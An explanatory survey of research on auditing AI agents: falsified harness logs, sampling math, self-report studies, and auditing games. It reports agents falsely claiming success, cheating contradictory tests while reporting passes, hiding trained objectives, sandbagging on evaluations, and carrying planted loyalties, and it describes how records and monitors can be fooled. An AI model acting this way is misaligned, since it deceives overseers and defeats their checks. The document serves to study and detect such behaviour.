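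Dai and colleagues modified aider, a coding agent's harness, so that it falsified its own record as it ran and kept a hash chain over that record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, but a separate log outside the harness exposed the falsehood in each one.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for the second log. The researchers asked two language models whether each record was a faithful account of its run. The first model judged 7 of the 14 records with omissions unfaithful, but it also judged 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful. The second judged 8 of the 14 records with omissions unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones. They did much better on the added sentences, with the first model flagging all 14 and the second flagging 11.

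Records can also omit actions when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The harness had rejected the missing calls, so the gaps would not hide a change to a file, but they would matter when checking a claim such as "I never tried to open that folder".

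The outside log in these experiments records every message between the harness and the model, every program that starts, and every file that changes. An automatic check compares this log and the harness's record against each other. In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed the rules for the comparison before 84 new runs and then altered copies of 66 of the records. The check found 64 of the alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 originals, but found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them.

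The researchers also tested a harness that misleads the model itself. In 14 runs, a small program changed the output of failing tests to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The messages in the log therefore contained the same false result, and a model that examined them concluded that the tests had passed. The other part of the log held the test program's exit code, the number it returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

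Even this log keeps a program's exit code but not its output, so a change to the last output of a run can go unnoticed if the harness never sends that output back to the model. The design also relies on the operator's honesty, because a dishonest operator could rewrite the log. For the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls and found that they matched the log exactly. Those copies would expose an operator who changed the messages, but they can't confirm which programs ran. The tasks took at most seven minutes each, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for days.

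The invented sentences show that Zhao's assumption of no false entries won't always hold. The three proofs still work without it, because allowing invented entries only adds possible histories. But it becomes harder to find a claim "contradicted", since an entry in the agent's log no longer establishes that the action happened. This matters little when the entry counts against whoever wrote it, as the agent's entry for tx-23 does. An entry that favours the agent needs confirmation from another writer.

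### What stays out of reach with every record present

Zhao applies the method to six claims that companies commonly make about agents. These four bear most directly on what an agent did.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Every external action is logged" | Each action with its arguments, matched in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
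| "A person approves every external transmission" | A grant that a user approved, covering each action and its arguments and valid when it ran | What the person understood; who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy's text and version, applied to the records for the two claims above | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures and hash chain checked against keys and a reference value that another party holds; a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |

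The limits in the right-hand column have different causes. Better engineering could reduce the first by closing off unrecorded routes. No log of approvals will show what a person understood when they gave approval, though an auditor could interview them. Whether an email discloses someone's identity depends on its content and on what the recipient already knows, so someone has to judge that even if the records include the full text.

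Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### What *Auditable Agents* measured

Zhao's method extends the work of Nian and colleagues from single actions to claims about many actions. Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor needs to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it met the policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A system can fail on any of these while doing well on the others.

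Nian and colleagues use two scores for the record of what happened. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that the record keeps for each recorded action. Suppose a log lists all 100 emails an agent sent, and reconstructing each one takes five fields: time, sender, recipient, attachment and approval. If the log keeps only the time and sender, its coverage is 100% but its fidelity is 40%. Nian and colleagues prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a policy requires, no one can determine from the log whether the agent followed the policy, no matter how many events it contains.

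Even a log that fully describes each completed action can easily omit the context. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent sends a modified version after a person approves it. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied from the start or tried to get around the rule.

The paper supports its case with three sets of measurements. The first is an automated security scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues treat these results as indirect evidence, reasoning that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. The count may also include many false positives. When they scanned another project with a later version of the scanner,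 automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives.

Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, inspects each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. This weakens the objection that detailed records would slow agents down too much. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but these results do not show that it would catch new attacks or actions that reach a tool by another route.

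The third set covers what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote each part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. With all agent identifiers removed, it scored between 21.51% and 24.45% on the paper's measure of attribution to the right agent, while comparison methods scored at most 4.17%. Even a perfect result would show only which agent wrote the text, not whether an agent had sent an email or deleted a file.

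Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and tested each one separately. They did not fully audit a single deployed system, and Zhao's method has not been tested that way either. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some of them, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### How many reports an auditor needs to check

A program can match thousands of log entries, but a person has to read the reports or emails when a claim depends on their meaning. An auditor may then have time only for a sample. If a share p of all reports is false and the auditor picks n at random, the probability that every report in the sample is true is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one false report, that probability must be no more than 5%:

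(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

With the formula's results rounded up, the auditor needs 59 reports if 5% of the reports are false, 299 if 1% are false, and 2,995 if 0.1% are false.

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws reports randomly and independently from a set much larger than the sample. It doesn't apply if the company chooses the reports. It can also mislead if all 59 reports come from one long session, because a single fault may have affected many of them or none.

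The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every false report in the sample. An auditor who recognizes only half of them needs 119 reports instead of 59 when 5% are false. A sample with 57 true reports and two undecidable ones also can't be counted as 59 true reports. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, the auditor first treats the items they could not examine as errors. If that would change the conclusion, they should look for other evidence and also consider why the documents are missing.

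Finally, the auditor must sample from a set that contains the false reports. According to the PCAOB standard, sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales, for example, should start from shipping documents instead of the sales ledger. Likewise, an auditor looking for an agent's unlogged emails should sample the gateway's deliveries. A sample from the agent's own log could not contain the fourth email in state E.

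Many claims are stronger than a sample with no false reports can support. If 59 randomly chosen reports all prove true, a false-report rate of 5% or more is unlikely, but a set of 10,000 reports could still include hundreds of false ones. Under Zhao's rule, the sample therefore cannot support a claim about "every" report, though finding a single false report would contradict that claim.

The result also applies to the whole set and may be weak evidence about a small part of it. Suppose the agent misreports only failed software releases, which make up 2% of its work. A random sample of 59 reports would contain about one on a failed release. The PCAOB standard allows auditors to divide items into similar groups and sample each group separately, so here the auditor could draw 59 reports from the failed releases alone.

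## Experiments that compare self-reports with a known truth

An auditor planning a sample needs to know roughly how often an agent's reports are false and how often a reader would notice. Researchers can estimate both in experiments where they control the setting and know what happened. They have run such experiments on agents' claims of success, the reasons models give, statements about internal state and admissions of misconduct.

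### Claims of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the state of a database in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A run passes only if the database ends in the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed. In 616 of these (36%), the agent still claimed to have completed the action, for example by telling the customer that a refund had gone through. In another 753, it admitted that it could not finish or passed the customer to a person, and the remaining messages were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by their wording, then checked 200 by hand and agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases.

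The 616 false claims come to about 6% of all runs, passed and failed. That is the better starting estimate for an auditor who picks reports without knowing which tasks failed. Some of the 616 may be partly true, because a run fails if any part of the final state is wrong. An agent that issued the refund but didn't change an address could be counted among them.

Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failures in the airline setting and 47% in the shop setting, but only 3% in the telecoms setting, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that independent checking may reduce false claims, but would want to see more settings of this kind before calling it the cause.

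In Advani's second dataset, AppWorld, coding agents work with simulated email, payment and shopping apps and write "success" or "fail" into a database at the end, so wording played no part. The agents wrote "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. These agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out designs that always write "success".

Advani also asked five language models to read customer-service runs and judge whether the agent had completed the task. Guessing would score 0.5, and none of the models scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language swayed their judgments. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on runs with known outcomes, scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data.

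Yang and colleagues had more success with FaithDetector, a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a coding agent's report with the transcript before it. On 419 reports, it scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The newer model may explain part of the gap between this result and Advani's, but the studies also differed in what they counted as the truth. Yang and colleagues used the transcript, which the detector could read, while Advani used the final state of the database. A detector that reads only the transcript would accept a report that accurately repeats a tool's wrong output. Yang and colleagues also could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims, because the records did not establish the state of the work.

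*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites that researchers had altered. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received a forged message that the request had succeeded, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99–100% of the altered runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but they were wrong in 55% and 58% of those, so an auditor would have had little more reason to believe their claims of success.

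Claims of success can be much more reliable than this. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compared robot-control agents' claims with an independent check of the outcome, over 75 attempts for each of three configurations. The counts imply that about 95% of success claims were true for the best configuration and about 73% for each of the other two. The best configuration also completed the most tasks, which by itself makes a success claim more likely to be true. It reported failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts, compared with 14 of 38 and 12 of 41 for the others.

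These comparisons can show that a self-report is wrong, but not why. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that some agents reported success after making no progress. They might have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the run, and their behaviour fits both explanations. Agents also failed to report real successes. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but did not report it in 201 of them.

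Agents can also mislead without making a false claim. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 left 61 of its 100 reviews incomplete. It disclosed the gap in 25 of them and falsely claimed full coverage in the other 36. Grok-4.6 left 82 incomplete. It falsely claimed full coverage in 8 of them and did not mention the gap in another 54. An auditor who tested only explicit claims would have rated Grok-4.6 more honest, though it misled readers in a larger share of its incomplete reviews.

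### An auditor inside the agent's software

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, designed an agent system around the assumption that an agent's report is unverified. It divides a long task into rounds, and a language model fills each of three roles:

- The manager keeps a list of what the task requires and what is already done, and sets the next piece of work. It has no direct access to the computer.
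- The executor does that work, then reports what it did and what problems it met. It starts each round without the history of earlier rounds.
- The auditor inspects the computer with read-only tools. It receives the executor's report and may use it to find the relevant files, but it does not see the executor's transcript or reasoning.

The auditor marks the work as complete, incomplete or blocked, and separately notes any sign of tampering. The manager can record a requirement as completed only on the basis of the auditor's findings. The software also checks for changes during the inspection, and an audit that alters the files under review cannot support a "completed" entry.

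On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine screen and command-line work, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 80.7% of tasks with the system, compared with 51.8% for the baseline, which ran the same model in Claude Code, a standard coding harness. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the share rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12 of 34 desktop tasks with the system and 7 with the baseline, but that baseline operated the computer differently, which may account for some of the gain. The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the system's tokens. In total, the system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench.

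These results measure the whole system, which differs from the baseline in its manager, fresh starts and auditor, so the gains cannot be credited to the auditor alone. Task scores also do not measure how often the auditor accepted a false report. The three roles normally used the same model, which could make the auditor prone to the executor's mistakes. The auditor is also part of the operator's own software, so its findings have the same weakness as any internal check.

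In one task, the agent had to apply heading styles through the menus of LibreOffice, a word processor. The baseline agent edited the document's underlying code instead, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. Under the new system, the executor used the menus, and the auditor read the file and confirmed that all 15 headings had the required style. To check a claim that the styles were applied through the menus, an auditor would also need a record of the actions, because editing the file directly could produce the same styles.

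### Reasons: planted hints

To test whether a model gives its real reasons, researchers need to know what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switches to the hinted answer only when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning (training that rewards results) led models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

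Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, and an answer key described as stolen. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

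The kind of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but the supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. An auditor might therefore find open rule-breaking in a chain of thought more often than an ordinary bias, such as a preference for an earlier answer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this experiment, nearly double the earlier figure. Young offers three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the new test accepted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement. The scoring method alone can change the result substantially. Young's main figures come from a single language model acting as judge, which gave 69.7% overall. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the first method gave 68.3% and the second 98.9%. Researchers know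 whether the answer changed, but deciding whether the text counts as an acknowledgement of the hint still requires judgement. Some models may also have changed their answers by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

Young then used a rougher keyword search to compare the chain of thought with the final answer, which is often the only part a user reads.

| Model | Hint mentioned in chain of thought | Hint mentioned in final answer |
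|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.5% | 28.6% |

For most of these models, an auditor with black-box access to only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements. However, a keyword search can't show whether a model relied on a hint or only mentioned it.

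### Internal state: inserted concepts

A model's statement about its internal state is harder to score, because researchers can rarely determine that state independently. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore created a known state. For example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept "dust". Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might insert "thoughts" into its network, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

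A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought, named the right concept, and reported the insertion before it had used the word. The last condition excludes cases where the model inferred the insertion from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an insertion, the production models never reported one. The vectors did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not alone explain the result.

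The ability depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Models also described what the insertion felt like, but the experiment could not check these descriptions.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested a model's claims about its intentions. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident, but after Lindsey inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it said the word was intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which is some evidence of introspection. The result also means that a model can sincerely claim an intention that somebody else put there.

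Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned whether such models detect an inserted thought or only that something is odd. They could not test Lindsey's Claude models, so they used open ones. They added a third condition that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt stating that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the choice was between an inserted thought and nothing, but they also classed many manipulated prompts as inserted thoughts. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The researchers concluded that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but did not claim that models lack the ability.

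*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) sets out a separate objection, that models can notice an anomaly without being able to identify the concept behind it. Lindsey did require models to identify the right concept, but reported success in only a fifth of trials.

A model can also deny something that its activations register. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default the model denied the insertion, but a technique that reads likely next words from the middle layers found clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the researchers first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported insertions 39.9% of the time, up from 0.3%, while false reports rose by only 0.6%.

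A single document in the prompt can therefore change what the same model reports about the same internal event. If an agent tells an auditor "I did not know this was a test", the denial may depend as much on how the auditor asked as on what the model represented during the run.

### Conduct: cheating and confession

Models vary at least as widely in how often they admit misconduct. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks in which a test contradicted the assignment, so the only way to pass was to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the contradictory test in 238. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 264 of 360 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those. Many of the other reports may have contained no false sentence, because "all tests pass"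 is literally true after a cheat. An auditor therefore has to check how the tests came to pass.

OpenAI has tried to train models to volunteer this information. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the method, published in 2025, in which the model answers and then writes a separate confession. Training rewards the confession for honesty regardless of the answer's score, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, a model had to write sentences of set lengths. It added incorrect word counts, such as "(12)", to its sentences, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

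The Decoder reports a 4.4% rate of "false negatives", cases in which the model broke a rule and hid it. A blog post, *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, reports that the model confessed to bad behaviour about 74% of the time. The two figures are compatible if the first is a share of all answers and the second a share of the bad ones. For example, if a model misbehaves in 17% of answers and confesses in 74% of those cases, the misbehaviour stays hidden in about 4.4% of all answers. An auditor who already suspects a particular answer should use the second figure, which implies roughly a one-in-four chance that the model will not confess.

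The same post points out that a model cannot confess to an error it has not detected, such as a failure that a tool reported as a success. The training also faces the human-simulator problem that Christiano and colleagues described. If the grader cannot detect a fault, answering "nothing to report" can earn the same reward as disclosing it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) followed up the work with further analysis of the training and a preliminary comparison with chain-of-thought monitoring. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) applied the idea to agents, training them to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. For GPT-4.1, this cut the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. That is a large improvement for a monitoring system, but the absence of a report still does not establish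 that an agent behaved well.

Confessions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned ordinary models about traits that researchers had planted only in other models, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four of these traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a detailed confession from a control model with no planted behaviour. The model described goals such as maximising engagement and collecting data, and the wording of the question largely determined the specifics.

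The rate of false confessions decides how much a confession is worth. Suppose an auditor sees a 10% chance that a model has some hidden trait, and that a model with the trait confesses 74% of the time. If models without it confess 20% of the time, a confession raises the probability to 29%:

0.10 × 0.74 / (0.10 × 0.74 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.29

If models without the trait confess only 2.5% of the time, a confession raises the probability that the tested model has the trait to 77%. The auditor can estimate this false-confession rate by putting the same questions to comparable models known to lack the trait.

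### How much weight a chain of thought can bear

The comparison of hints in reasoning and answers suggests that a chain of thought usually gives an auditor more information than the final message. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it does not match the model's computation exactly, as long as its content varies with the behaviour that matters. How closely it varies depends on the model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examined the reasoning of four small models in runs where they had demonstrably cheated the scoring. Two Qwen coding models acknowledged the cheating in about 70% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 0.4% and Gemma-3-12B in none.

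These rates determine how much an auditor can learn from reasoning that contains no admission of cheating. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 20% chance that an agent cheated, and assume that honest runs never contain an admission. If the agent admits cheating in 70% of the runs in which it cheats, reasoning without an admission lowers the probability to about 7%. If it never admits cheating, the probability stays at 20%. Auditors seldom know which case applies, because the rates come from other models and tasks. Developers have also reported that reasoning has become less informative in some newer models.

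Admissions are more useful than silence because they are specific. If an agent's reasoning contains a plan to weaken a failing test, the auditor knows which file's history to open, and that history can show whether the agent carried out the plan. A confession, or a claim such as "I backed up the database first", also gives the auditor something to look for. But an agent may plan an action and never take it, and false confessions show that even a statement against the agent's own interest needs checking. If the file's history is gone, the auditor has reason to be suspicious but cannot tell whether the agent weakened the test.

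## Experiments that vary what the auditor may see

Unlike a weakened test, some facts about a model leave no trace in a file's history. For example, a developer or an attacker could train a model to favour one politician or hide an ability, and to deny it when asked. Researchers study these cases with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden trait and a second group, which doesn't know the trait, tries to find it. Giving auditors different kinds of access also provides some evidence about how much each kind helps.

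### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, so it had apparently learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. Further training taught it to conceal this objective.

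Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send messages through an interface, did not. The successful methods included behavioural attacks, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool explained below.

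This result fits Casper and colleagues' case against black-box audits, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and one team failed, it would be the interface-only team one time in four by chance. The teams also audited only one model. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series of paper summaries, points out that with so few test models, nobody can tell whether a tool works in general or only suits the way researchers built those models.

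The game also cannot show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, because three teams had both and the fourth had neither. Separating the two effects would require one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

### Reading the training data

A later paper, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gives some evidence about training data alone. The researchers trained Qwen models to encourage violence that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. Telling black-box auditors which users set off the behaviour did not help them find it. Even when auditors were given the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in only 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

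The researchers also mixed the harmful training conversations into ordinary ones, drew 100 at random, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each from 1 to 5 for concern. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were harmful. When 3.125% was harmful, 1 of the 3 with the top rating was. At the higher share, a random 100 would contain about 12 harmful conversations, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them. But an auditor needs only one harmful conversation to start an investigation, and it would show both the politician and the behaviour.

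The experiment shows that outside-the-box access can expose a planted trait that black-box questioning misses, even without access to the weights. But these counts are small, and an attacker might be able to write training data that looks harmless. The experiment also included no white-box methods, so it can't show whether the data is more useful than the weights.

### Three ways to read activations

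A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built probes for deception. They told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with a true or false statement, and recorded the activations. They then looked for the direction that best separates the two groups. For a new activation vector a, a probe of this kind computes

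score = w · a + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score means that the activations resemble those of the dishonest character. It is a false alarm if the model is not deceiving anyone, for instance because an unusual style of writing happens to raise the score.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so an auditor can read labels such as "AI regulation" or "programming problems" instead of raw numbers. Many features are active on almost any text. To rank these lower, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, multiplied each feature's average activity in the prompt by log(1/d), where d is the share of a large body of text on which the feature is active.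 The auditor has a false alarm when a feature looks suspicious but is active for an innocent reason. For example, a deception feature may be active because the prompt mentions lying.

Other methods put activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model, the oracle, to answer questions about activations. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt, copies its activations, and asks the oracle a question such as "Is this statement true?" Software adds the copied activations to the oracle's own at marked positions in the question, and the oracle writes an answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders as a related method. These pair a network that describes an activation in words with one that reconstructs the activation from the description.

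These methods raise a false alarm when they fluently describe something the activations do not contain. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles often guessed wrongly and usually gave an answer even when confidence was low, because nothing in the training taught them to express uncertainty. An oracle might also only recover the words of the prompt. To test this, the researchers trained models on invented biographies, gave them prompts containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained ones, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore drew on something beyond the prompt, though most of their answers were wrong.

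Auditors can look for false alarms by running the same tool on the model as it was before the suspect training. If the signal is just as strong in that earlier model, the training didn't cause it. Cywiński and colleagues made this comparison and found that information from the original models gave their auditor little or no help. An outside auditor can make this comparison only if the developer also supplies the earlier model.

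### Auditors who accused the wrong models

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, used their probes in a game about sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

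In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes. They classified one model correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models, and were confident that only Cedar should be deployed. The game's rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the auditors may have been less certain than they said.

The probes had given consistently high scores on Cedar, which pointed to the right answer. The auditors trusted the transcripts over this white-box evidence because they weren't sure what the probes had learned, and because double negatives also raised the scores. They knew about these false alarms but could not correct for them.

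In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and its scores rose so sharply that they changed their verdict. But training can also teach a benign model something new. One improved by 10 percentage points on science questions, and the auditors continued to suspect it. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the auditors had run out of time to try it.

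One of the models the auditors wrongly accused was a copy of a small model they already knew to be benign, with extra layers that changed nothing. They expected a larger model to perform better, so they read the copy's ordinary mistakes as deliberate. In an easier trial game, where the benign models had no odd habits, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations. The game run by Marks and colleagues had no benign models designed to mislead, so its three successes don't show how often the teams would have accused a normal model.

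### Black-box and white-box tools on the same secrets

Cywiński and colleagues compared auditing tools on three sets of models. They trained the first to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the second to follow an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it, and the third to answer as if they knew the user's gender while denying that they did. A small language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from each tool's output.

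Two black-box techniques were the most effective. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The idea is that the model may have learned secrecy only for its own replies. Both techniques revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which reads likely next words from the middle layers, usually helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations at that moment.

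Activation oracles narrowed the gap between white-box and black-box methods. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles scored 59% on the encoded instructions and 21% on the secret words, compared with 52% and 4% for the best earlier white-box method. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

### AuditBench: 56 models and an AI auditor

Human teams are scarce, and each can audit a model blind only once, so some researchers use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three such agents. Anthropic reports that the agents uncovered hidden goals in testing and that it uses them to help audit its own models.

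In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an agent to compare tools on a much larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many replies. Others, such as giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, appear only in certain settings. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting to it.

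The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
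| One of the same three, with a second model writing varied prompts for it | 51.6–58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated black-box auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters activations to make replies more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with some models and hindered with others. Among models given the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents and stayed at about 34% on those trained on example conversations. On models given the stronger training, agents with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat. For the hardest group of models, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

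These averages include some large effects. One model argued against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with the best black-box tools. The sparse autoencoder helped because it surfaced features about AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. No white-box tool revealed the bias towards Anthropic's researchers, but user persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, did so by producing users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

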